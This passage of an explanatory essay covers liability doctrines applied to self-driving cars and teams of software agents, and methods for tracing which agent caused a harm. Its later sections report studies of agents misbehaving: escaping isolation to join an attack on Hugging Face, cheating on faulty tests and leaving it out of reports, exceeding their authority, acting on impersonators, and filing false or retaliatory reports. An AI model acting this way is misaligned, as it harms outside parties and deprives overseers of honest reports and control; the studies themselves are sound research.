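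The comparison does not show whether the original drivers could have avoided those deaths, because the simulated human takes over from Waymo's software and starts with its speed and position. In one case, the original driver was going slightly below the speed limit while the software drove at the limit, and the simulated human's crash was more dangerous than the real one. An investigator judging the original driver would have to start the reference driver at the original speed, which Scanlon and colleagues leave to future studies.

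The right starting speed for the reference driver also depends on the legal question. Suppose a speeding driver hits someone who ran a red light. Starting the reference driver at the illegal speed tests whether the speeder still had a last chance to avoid the crash. Starting at the speed limit tests whether the crash would have happened without the speeding. The speeder may pass the first test and fail the second, and comparative negligence counts a failure of either.

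The study's four researchers all worked for Waymo, which also supplied the simulator, the reference driver and the rules for excluding cases. The outside reconstructions remove one source of bias. But 16 emergencies from one suburb are a small sample, and a difference of two crashes could easily be chance.

### Crashes that other people start

Waymo's cars have since driven far enough for real crashes to provide evidence. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and it compares crash rates regardless of fault. According to the company's figure, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the first 220 million miles than human drivers have in the same areas.

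The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. However, Waymo supplied the mileage and filed the crash reports.

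In a collision between two cars, usually one driver starts the conflict and the other responds. A car that never started a conflict, but responded no better than people do, would therefore still have a little under half the usual number of crashes. Waymo's cars had about a third. This suggests that they also avoid some crashes when others start the conflict, but the difference is small and the calculation is rough.

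Data on which car hits the other support the same conclusion. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports from all operators of driverless cars for 2021 to 2024. In rear-end crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. Human drivers hit and are hit equally often. Abrupt braking by the driverless cars could also explain this ratio, but Jang found no sign of it in how the cars were moving at impact.

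The newsletter Understanding AI read the crash reports one by one. *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviews 45 serious crashes over six months. The Waymo car was standing still in 24 of them, and another vehicle hit it from behind in 7 more. A later review, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, covers 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and again finds many serious mistakes by other drivers. A car stopped at a red light has practically no chance to avoid a truck coming up behind it. Deciding whether a moving Waymo car could have avoided a crash would require reconstructing that crash.

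Operators write the reports, so the descriptions in them are not neutral evidence. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the separately recorded point of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. The language model identified it as such in only 7, even though its instructions were to go by the contact alone. A jury that relied on the operator's description might make the same mistake.

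### What a system should have predicted

A reference driver can react only after recognizing a danger, so someone has to decide which dangers are foreseeable, meaning that the driver should expect them. *Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Virginia and two other universities, proposes computing this. The researchers object to the current practice of treating events as foreseeable if they fall within limits derived from simulations, because an event that nobody simulated then counts as unforeseeable.

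The method uses Learned Hand's formula, B < P × L. Experts first build a library of scenarios that define how a reasonable automated car behaves. The benchmark is a car rather than a human driver because a machine may predict some movements better than a person but fail to understand a cyclist who tries to make eye contact. The burden B is the difference in cost between what the reasonable car would have done and what the actual car did. P × L is the average loss over the possible outcomes.

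In their example, a ball rolls into the road and a child runs after it. They calculate the result for a quiet neighborhood and for a busy highway:

| | Neighborhood | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Moment chosen | 3 s before impact | 2 s before impact |
| Chance of death | 60% | 45% |
| Burden of stopping | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Average loss | 1,162,965 | 868,190 |
| Result | Foreseeable | Unforeseeable |

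The highway burden is large because the car behind might hit the stopping car and kill its passengers. The burden is slightly more than the 1,869,000 that the researchers assign to one death, so the calculation treats a fatal rear-end crash as practically certain. If the burden were less than about 46% of that figure, the result would reverse.

A more basic objection is that the formula tests for carelessness, not foreseeability. In the highway example, the car itself calculates that the child has a 45% chance of dying two seconds later. That harm is foreseeable, even if stopping would endanger more people than it saved. "Reasonable not to stop" would be a more accurate label than "unforeseeable".

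A more useful part of the proposal for last clear chance is what Kraus and colleagues call the "zone of potential", the period when the car can already predict the harm and can still prevent it. They chose three seconds in their neighborhood example because the car could not yet predict the accident at four seconds and could no longer avoid it at two. They leave open how to find this period in a real case, which matters because an investigator who looked only at the final second would find that almost nobody could have avoided the harm.

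### A supervisor's chance may exist only on paper

Many automated systems have a human supervisor who is supposed to step in when the software fails, and who in theory always has the last chance to prevent harm. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, showed that this last chance may mean little in practice. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night, while an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reconstructs the final seconds.

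| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s before impact | The car's radar detects Herzberg |
| 1.2 s before | The software recognizes an imminent collision but holds back its response for one second |
| About 1 s before | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s before | A warning sounds and the car starts to slow |
| 0.02 s before | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 s after | The operator brakes |

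For more than four seconds the software kept switching its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements and so could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although such crossings are easy to foresee on a city street.

Uber had added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. It relied on the operator to act in such emergencies, but the software did not alert her until the delay had ended. A car that braked immediately would have hit Herzberg at about 25 miles per hour instead of 39, according to a rough calculation using the fixed-delay model's braking force. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system switched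 on. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The operator looked at her phone repeatedly during the trip. The safety board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing causes. Further factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

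The operator looked up too late to avoid the crash, since the fixed-delay driver needs 1.15 s just to begin braking. She had a chance earlier but lost it by looking at her phone. As with the driver who neglected his brakes, English courts would have counted this as a missed last chance and most American courts would not. Neither answer accounts for the several chances that Uber gave up. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

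Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. She named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its maker. One of her examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left surprised pilots to work out what was happening.

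One reply is that supervisors accept a duty to watch. Uber paid the Tempe operator to do so, and the software did not force her to look at a phone. Singh and Singh (2025) report in *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* that German law also requires the driver of an automated car to stay alert and ready to take over. Supervisors would also have less reason to watch carefully if they bore no responsibility.

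That reply justifies giving the supervisor some of the fault, but not all of it. IIHS notes that monotonous supervision can cause attention fatigue and that many drivers trust partial automation too much. A company that relies on a person to watch an empty road for hours can foresee that the person will sometimes stop watching. A jury that assigns fault shares can hold both responsible, as one did in 2025 when it divided fault between Tesla and a driver who had relied on Autopilot. Last clear chance would tend to put the whole loss on the supervisor, because the supervisor's job is to act last.

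The supervisor has a stronger defense when the software hands back control at the last moment. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a protected period after a handover, during which the human would not be legally at fault for failing to prevent a crash. Without one, a manufacturer could escape responsibility by having its software switch off just before impact. Regulation 157 already gives drivers some time to respond. If a driver ignores a request to take over, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. At 20 m/s, a car travels 200 m in that time.

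A fixed period is easy to apply but will sometimes be wrong. It may be too short for someone who has been asleep, and it could excuse an alert driver who saw a child in the road and did nothing. A better version would presume that the human had no real chance to avoid the harm during the period, but let the manufacturer prove otherwise, for example with video showing that the driver was watching the road. The manufacturer would also have to show exactly when its system requested the handover. The UN rules of June 2026 should help, since they require automated vehicles to store safety-relevant data.

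## What a software agent should do when another agent breaks a rule

A self-driving car can measure its distance from a driver who runs a red light, and its designers know in advance which of the two had to stop. Language-model agents have less information for judging another agent's conduct. These programs use a language model, like those behind chatbots, to choose actions such as editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Agents run by different companies now share accounts, markets and message channels, where one may find evidence that another is breaking a rule.

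Software agents have no equivalent of the ship rules to determine which of them must give way or raise the alarm. They sometimes improvise conventions. In July 2026, OpenAI was running hacking tests on agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to share an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents used signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting one another's work, but these signals did not protect Hugging Face. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people set the rules for a future network of agents. The agents would operate in markets cut off from the open internet, with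 audits and human checks before anything affects outside systems.

An agent also can't directly observe who it is dealing with. It sees names and messages, which are easy to fake. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email, chat accounts and control of their own computers. One researcher changed his display name to that of the owner of an agent called Ash. Ash refused his requests in the original channel, where his unchanged account number revealed the deception, but accepted the same false name in a new private channel and deleted its own memory files.

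The harm that evasive action might do is equally uncertain. Braking slows a car predictably, but locking a suspicious account might stop a theft or cut off a hospital's supplies, and the agent often can't tell which.

### A candidate duty

Last clear chance already depended on the responder's knowledge, time and means. An equivalent duty for software needs two more conditions, authority and the absence of new harm. An agent would have to respond to another agent's violation if:

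1. it knows of the violation, or would know if it had made the checks its task required;
2. it has the time, the tools and its deployer's permission to prevent or reduce the harm;
3. it can do so without causing new harm.

It should then choose the least drastic response that is likely to work.

An agent can be said to know of a violation when the material it has processed contains evidence that its model can interpret. If "should know" covers only what the checks required by its task would reveal, the agent doesn't have to police everything it can reach. Beyond those checks, it may assume, as a driver does, that others are taking care until there is a sign that they aren't.

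The wagon driver in *Davies v. Mann* needed nobody's permission to slow down, but a software agent's tools often let it do things it has no authority to do, such as locking an account. The third condition corresponds to the rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety against swerving into another car. If the responder breached the duty, its company would share the fault, but the rule-breaker would not be excused.

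American law generally doesn't require a bystander to rescue a stranger, so an agent's duty to respond when another agent breaks a rule is easiest to defend when its own next step would complete the harm. An agent that only observes the violation should rarely have to do more than tell its user.

### A purchasing agent finds a borrowed login

Suppose a factory's purchasing agent must check the delivery record before it approves a supplier's $40,000 invoice. According to the record, the supplier's sales agent confirmed the delivery using the login of the factory's warehouse manager. The login may be stolen, or the manager may have lent it to the supplier while a scanner was broken. Holding the invoice costs $500 in late fees. Locking the supplier's account would halt other deliveries and cost $10,000 if the explanation is innocent.

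| Response | If the login is stolen | If the manager lent it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | The factory loses $40,000 and the thief keeps the login | No cost |
| Refuse to approve the invoice | The payment is safe, but the thief keeps the login | $500 |
| Warn the sales agent | The thief may hide the evidence or move faster | The supplier can explain |
| Report to a person at the factory | The factory can cancel the login, if someone reads the report in time | A few minutes of work |
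| Lock the supplier's account | The theft stops | $10,000 |

By Learned Hand's formula, holding the invoice is worthwhile if the chance of theft is above 500 ÷ 40,000, or 1.25%. Holding it already saves the $40,000, so the only reason left to lock the account is to prevent whatever else a thief could do with the login, and the agent doesn't know what that is. If locking the account were the only way to save the money, it would be worthwhile if the chance of theft were above 20%, the point at which the expected saving of $8,000 equals the expected cost of a wrongful lock.

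The agent should therefore hold the invoice and report to a person immediately. That person can phone the warehouse manager and decide whether to warn the supplier. An agent that only refused would protect this invoice but leave an unauthorized party with the login.

If the system will pay automatically in ten minutes and nobody answers the agent, refusing won't stop the payment, and only a lock would. The agent should use one if the factory has authorized emergency locks. Otherwise, it should keep trying to reach someone, and most of the factory's own share of the fault would come from providing neither an emergency power nor a person on call.

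### Agents refuse more often than they report

In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) gave four models routine tasks such as checking a reservation. The web page needed for each task contained a note from one AI to another, such as a request to cancel the booking and conceal the change. The agent told its user about a message meant for another AI in only 16 of the 128 sessions with a harmful note in plain text, and all 16 used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Counting any mention of an incoming message raises the total to 36. When the user's instructions included one sentence asking to hear about such messages, the stricter count rose from 16 to 127.

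The agents very rarely followed the notes. Harm occurred in 6 of 512 sessions with a harmful note, although half of those notes were in a simple code that agents often failed to read. Because the added sentence covered all messages to other agents, users also heard about harmless plain-text notes in 116 of 128 sessions. A person who receives that many reports may stop reading them.

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put three agents of the same model on a team and gave each a programming task with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. In some teams, a scripted fourth member said that it had cheated and that everyone did. Of the 420 agents in those teams, 332 read the message and about 126 told the user about it. The two Claude models did so in 87% to 97% of cases and the other five models in 0% to 20%. Only two agents urged the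 cheater to confess. The instructions told agents not to discuss their tasks with one another, which may explain why they stayed silent in the chat but not why most left the message out of their reports to the user.

The fourth member's message also influenced the others. Of the DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, 78% cheated when the fourth member said nothing, 98% when it admitted cheating, and 45% when it said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why. The effect was much smaller across all seven models, because some always cheated and others never did. Still, the result suggests that an agent can help by objecting openly, even if the rule-breaker ignores it.

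Training can weaken agents' reporting of violations without weakening their refusal to take part. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of up to nine copies of one model on a shared reward. At every stage of training, at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. But the agents' reports to humans declined in two of three test scenarios, an attempted takeover and a cyberattack. The researchers suspect this happened because training did not reward outside reporting, but they did not test that explanation.

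The Hugging Face attack shows the harm that can follow when agents don't report a violation. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, more than 90% quickly joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' reasoning showed that they recognized the attack was out of scope and unethical but wanted to help their peers. One agent identified the activity as malicious and decided not to take part, but the attack went on without it. An early report to a person might have ended the attack.

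### Why teams miss what a single agent would fix

Agents in a team may also fail to act because each treats the problem as someone else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured it by giving the same work to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design.

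One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in a test group of 100 would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Programs written by teams of Mythos Preview, the strongest model, caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs the model wrote alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the two weakest models.

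A language model then read the transcripts to check whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. The table shows each arrangement's average gain over an ordinary team and how much of that gain remains after accounting for these three behaviors.

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught | Gain that the behaviors don't explain |
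|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both | 32 points | 12 points |

The three behaviors account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The model that labeled the transcripts had information about how each run ended, which could have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. The safety document, which the manager wrote and shared before dividing the work, hardly changed these behaviors. It seems to have made each agent more cautious within its own part of the work.

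The safety lead was one programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible, using mutual review, and requiring programmers to take concerns to the manager did not reliably work. This is a problem for the candidate duty, which would bind every agent that meets its conditions. In a shared system, the duty is more likely to work if it is assigned to one named agent.

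The evidence is weaker on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. Teams there scored 3 to 17 points below single agents. A safety lead and document together closed most of the gap for all but one model, but the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were Anthropic's. No agent in these tasks broke a rule, so the results show how agents treat a problem outside their assigned part, not how they treat an agent that breaks one.

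Each team also had a manager who could appoint the lead. The factory and its supplier have no common manager, so either each would have to appoint an agent for its own side, or the operator of the ordering system would have to appoint one for both.

### False reports and faked violations

Dishonest agents can use a duty to report against honest ones. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated marketing agents competing for users' votes under a rule that removed any agent another one reported. Half the agents used a model trained on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to marketing. These agents filed false reports against competitors, and the rule removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. But in a fishing simulation, agents using the same model filed mostly accurate reports, since overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

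Ye and Steinhardt then tried better ways of handling reports. The scores below compare them with removing agents at random, which scores 1.

| What happens after a report | Marketing | Competing chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| The accused is removed | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| The accused is removed if a check confirms the report | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| The same, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 |
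| Reports count according to the reporter's record | 2.76 | 2.39 |

The last method gives each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that a check confirmed, f is the number that a check rejected, and k is the weight of each rejection. A new agent starts at two thirds, just enough for a single report to trigger a check. If k is 3, an agent with ten confirmed and ten rejected reports falls to about 0.07, and ten such agents would have to report to trigger a check. An honest agent that makes a single mistake can recover.

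Removing agents whose reports were rejected worked best in most of the tests where dishonest agents were explicitly told to abuse the system. Among the competing chatbots in the table, however, it did worse than chance, partly because honest agents sometimes make mistakes. A duty to report should therefore protect agents whose reports are reasonable but wrong. Retaliation is also a risk, since a few dishonest agents threatened competitors or tried to recruit others to report those competitors.

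Two incidents in *Agents of Chaos* show that the harm an accusation does depends heavily on who receives it. A researcher asked an agent named Ash to delete an email containing her password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with her approval it wiped its own email setup. This cut off its access to the owner's mail but left the message on the server. Another agent then put Ash on an "arrests" list for credential theft, although the password was the researcher's and she had requested the deletion. In a later test, a researcher posing as Ash's owner fabricated an accusation against a named man, and Ash emailed it to all its contacts. In both cases, a private report to the owner would have done far less damage.

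Faked rules can also lead an agent to act against innocent parties. Ash kept a link to a set of community rules that a researcher could edit. The researcher added a list of banned members and a special day for getting other agents to shut down. Ash then removed people from the chat server and emailed another agent to try to make it shut down.

Confirmation helps only if it comes from an independent source. When an email claimed that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, two agents checked by messaging the owner's chat account, which the impostor would have controlled if the claim were true. Each also took the other's agreement as support. The factory should therefore phone its warehouse manager, since a message to the borrowed login might reach the thief.

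Warnings between potential victims worked better. One agent told another that a researcher's requests for files looked like manipulation. The second agent had already complied once, but it agreed to refuse in future and asked their owner for guidance.

### Helping without permission

Agents that are eager to help can also exceed their authority. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examines agents that do one another favors outside the intended workflow. The favor rate fell from 86% with a shared message channel to 20% without one, and agents stopped volunteering favors. Even when agents addressed their requests only to administrators, as instructed, others who saw the requests in the shared channel acted on them. An agent that sees a violation in a shared channel might step in just as readily.

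Srinivasan and colleagues accept that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because agents that take the initiative can cause harm. This is a good reason to restrict locking and deleting but a poor reason to stay silent, since a mistaken private report takes up a few minutes of someone's time, while a mistaken lock in the factory example costs $10,000. The duty to refuse and report can therefore be strict, while blocking should require advance permission. Companies would still have to watch for partners that grow careless because another firm's agent catches their errors, just as the donkey's owner grew careless when he could rely on the driver.

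The factory could, for example, let its agent freeze a login for an hour when a payment is imminent and nobody responds. The freeze would end automatically unless a person extended it. The agent would have to record what it had seen, and this record would also help anyone who later had to work out which agent was responsible.

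## Tracing a harm through a team of software agents

Before a court can divide fault among several companies, someone has to establish what each company's agent did. For a team of language-model agents, the main evidence is the log, a record of the messages the agents exchanged and the tools they used, which can run to more than a hundred steps. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for searching the log to find which agent, and which of its steps, caused a task to fail or a harm to occur.

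### From a log to a decisive step

The usual definition of the error that caused a failure comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A mistaken step in a failed log is a decisive error if the task would have succeeded with a correct step in its place, keeping the earlier steps the same and letting the later ones adjust. If a log contains several decisive errors, the definition selects the earliest. Negligence law uses the same test for cause in fact, except that a court doesn't have to pick the earliest error.

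*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings shared. At step 12, a browsing agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, an assistant agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in one ranking, and counted the film below it instead. At step 19, the team answered five when the right number was six. Their software links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used, here 12 to 16 to 19. It then flags suspicious steps, follows their effects along the links, and has a language model judge which correction would have made the task succeed. In this example, the software selected step 16.

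Zhang and colleagues also built the first benchmark for such methods, Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed attempts by 127 agent systems to answer questions that require research. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, look for the same answers in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half it judged to contain the mistake. It named the right agent most often when it read the whole log (53.5% of the time) and the right step most often when it read step by step (14.2%). Random guessing would have been right about 21% of the time for the agent and 12% for the step. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130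 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

The methods did better when their results were combined across all the logs from one system, and each correctly identified the agent that failed most often. That could help an insurer set premiums, but a claimant has to prove what happened in a single case.

### How far the methods moved in 2026

By October 2026, Deng and colleagues could identify the right step in just over half of the Who&When logs. Part of the gain came from newer language models, and the rest came from tracing how errors spread. With the same new model, GLM-5.2, the best of the three 2025 methods found the right step in 31.5% of logs. A similar error-tracing method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found about 45% of the steps even with the older GPT-4o.

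| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best 2025 methods, GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 69% | 45% |
| Who&When | Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Planted errors | Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The method that Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) present in *CoLFA* may already have beaten the record. They report that it has better step accuracy than ten earlier methods and processes 66% to 90% less text than the most accurate of them, but they did not compare it with Deng and colleagues' method.

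The Who&When percentages measure agreement with the experts, who labeled the failures by reading the logs without rerunning the tasks. Who&When Pro avoids this weakness because its makers know which step was decisive. *ReCast* (2026) describes the benchmark as containing 12,326 failures, each made by planting one error in a successful run and keeping the run only if the task then failed.

Planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. The method in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) located 90.9% of planted errors in the benchmark's text logs, but only 27.1% of errors in the natural failures that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected from three agent systems. Length explains some of the gap, since the logs with planted errors average about 6 steps and the natural ones about 27. But the method still found 86.8% of the planted errors when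 the content words were hidden, which suggests that it relied partly on the form of a planted step. On agent systems absent from its training, it was right in 49% of logs, no more often than a rule that always blames the last step. It did beat that rule when each system counted equally.

In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found such a shortcut in their own data. Their editing had left a mark in the logs, and a simple rule that looked for the mark found every planted fault. They did not count the results from that test as evidence. When a company offers a tool to prove that its agent was not at fault, a court should ask whether the tool's accuracy was measured on natural failures or planted ones.

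### The right agent, the right step and the experts who disagree

An agent may act many times in one log, so an attribution method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore treats agent accuracy as the coarser measure. A claimant may need to know only the agent to work out which company to sue. To prove negligence, the claimant usually needs to identify the step too, because it points to the company's decision behind it, such as leaving out a check.

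Early decisive steps can be especially hard to find. In one of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, their method found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of the log but only 8% of those in the first third. If courts relied on such a method, they would more easily trace harm to companies whose agents act late, and blame could shift toward the end of the chain, as it did under last clear chance.

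Experts also disagree about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts marked every step they thought had led to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that any expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. One expert might blame an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another finds that order acceptable. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by counting reasonable answers as wrong.

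Letting annotators mark any number of steps probably increased the disagreement, since people differ less when they must choose one. When Chen and colleagues' annotators each chose one, their agreement was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, a tool that reports a single step with no alternatives hides disagreement that a jury ought to hear about.

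### Rerunning the events

A log cannot show what would have happened if one step had been different. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames a failure on something earlier in the log should test that claim by restoring the system to a saved point, changing only that thing in what the agent sees, and letting the system continue.

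An investigator who compares restored copies of a system only with one another can miss a faulty reconstruction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers restored it, every copy matched the original. The test used no language model, and the final result never changed.

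Exact replay may be impossible with a commercial language model, because the same input can produce different outputs. An investigator then has to rerun the task many times, both unchanged and with one step corrected. If the harm recurs in 19 of 20 unchanged runs but only 3 of 20 corrected runs, the step very likely mattered. If it still recurs in 15 of the corrected runs, the step probably did not decide the outcome.

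So far, rerunning has improved accuracy only slightly. Chen and colleagues raised their step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, with reruns that went just three steps past the change. Some failures have no single cause. *CARE* (2026), which describes a customer-service system, reruns failures with a different model, different instructions or different tools, and keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown" when none of these changes isolates the cause.

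### Three agents and an overdose

Suppose a clinic's intake agent, a software company's dosing agent and a pharmacy's dispensing agent handle a prescription for a child who weighs 44 pounds, or 20 kilograms. The correct dose is 2 mg per kilogram, or 40 mg, but the child receives 88 mg and falls ill.

| Agent | What it did | What it should have done | Outcome if only this step changes |
|---|---|---|---|
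| Intake | Entered the weight as "44" | Entered "44 lb", as the clinic requires | 88 mg, because the dosing agent reads only the number |
| Dosing | Assumed kilograms and calculated 88 mg | Asked the clinic for the missing unit | 40 mg |
| Dispensing | Released the drug despite an automatic overdose alert | Held the order for a pharmacist | No overdose |

The intake agent made the first error. That error would have been harmless on its own, because the dosing agent had instructions to ask about missing units. Under the Who&When definition, the dosing agent made the decisive error, because its step is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have prevented the overdose. The dispensing agent had the last chance to catch the mistake.

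Last clear chance would therefore place the fault on the pharmacy. Under comparative negligence, a jury could divide the fault between the software company and the pharmacy. The clinic's agent also made a mistake, but on these facts it made no difference.

A rerun with "44 lb" shows that the dosing agent ignores units. Someone who only read the log would probably blame the missing unit, because the log shows a weight without a unit followed by a calculation in the wrong unit. The finding also depends on which correction the investigator enters. If it had been "20 kg", the dose would have been right, and the intake agent's error would have counted as decisive.

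Chen and colleagues instead place the failure at the point where it became inevitable, so if a later agent has the job of catching a mistake and misses it, they blame that agent. If the dispensing agent's job includes acting on alerts, the overdose was avoidable until the agent released the drug, and the decisive error is the pharmacy's. This is close to the doctrine of last clear chance. The same log can therefore yield different culprits under the two benchmarks, and each company would have reason to prefer the definition that clears its own agent.

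### Harm from a task that succeeded

Who&When and similar benchmarks start from a failed task, usually a wrong answer, and look for the correction that would have made it succeed. This method can't trace a harm to an outsider when the task itself succeeds. The pharmacy's log, for example, would show an order filled on time, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done well on their tests and still harmed the company.

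An investigator can adapt the method by asking which correction would have prevented the harm. This requires evidence from outside the log, such as the child's hospital records, and the harm may appear weeks after the last entry. The investigator must also consider a wider range of possible causes. *POIROT* (2026) describes a test closer to such cases. The test simulates a clinical team with seven components, including software agents, equipment and a parent who presses for more therapy sessions than the protocol allows. Each component may or may not be at fault, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible answers.

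### When the agents belong to different companies

A company that runs every agent in a team can read the full log. In the overdose case, the clinic, the software company and the pharmacy each hold part of the log, and each may have reason to keep its part private.

An investigator first has to know whose agent sent each message. A display name is not enough, as the researcher who impersonated Ash's owner showed. A digital signature is more reliable. Each company registers a public key, and its agent signs messages with the matching private key, which nobody else should have. Anyone can then check which company's key signed a message, although a valid signature doesn't rule out that a thief stole the key or an outsider tricked the agent. Each message should also identify the version of the model and its instructions, since the company may change both soon after an accident.

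The logs have to be tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected. A common method adds to each entry a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The software company could still recompute the entire log, so it has to give its latest fingerprint to someone else at regular intervals. If the dosing agent attached the latest fingerprint to every message to the pharmacy, the company could not rewrite earlier entries without contradicting the pharmacy's copy. This method doesn't prove that an entry was true when the agent wrote it.

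Investigators need access to private records because these often contain the most useful evidence. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, leaving only what the agents had written, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17% and agent accuracy from 66% to 54%. In the overdose case, the missing material would include the dosing agent's instruction to ask about units, and without it nobody could show that the agent had ignored an instruction. The software company may regard its instructions as a trade secret, and the logs contain a child's medical data. One solution is a neutral investigator who reads everything and publishes only the findings. The companies would also have to preserve the versions of their systems that were running that day, or nobody could rerun the events.

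Failing to find a culprit does not prove anyone innocent, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, an incomplete record and a weak method can produce the same low score. A company that kept poor logs should not benefit from that uncertainty.

### A chain with no unique end

Even complete logs may not settle who is ultimately responsible. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) approaches the problem through promise theory, which describes cooperation among agents that can each make promises only about their own behavior. This leads to what Burgess calls the Downstream Principle, under which whoever receives something decides whether to accept it and is responsible for that decision.

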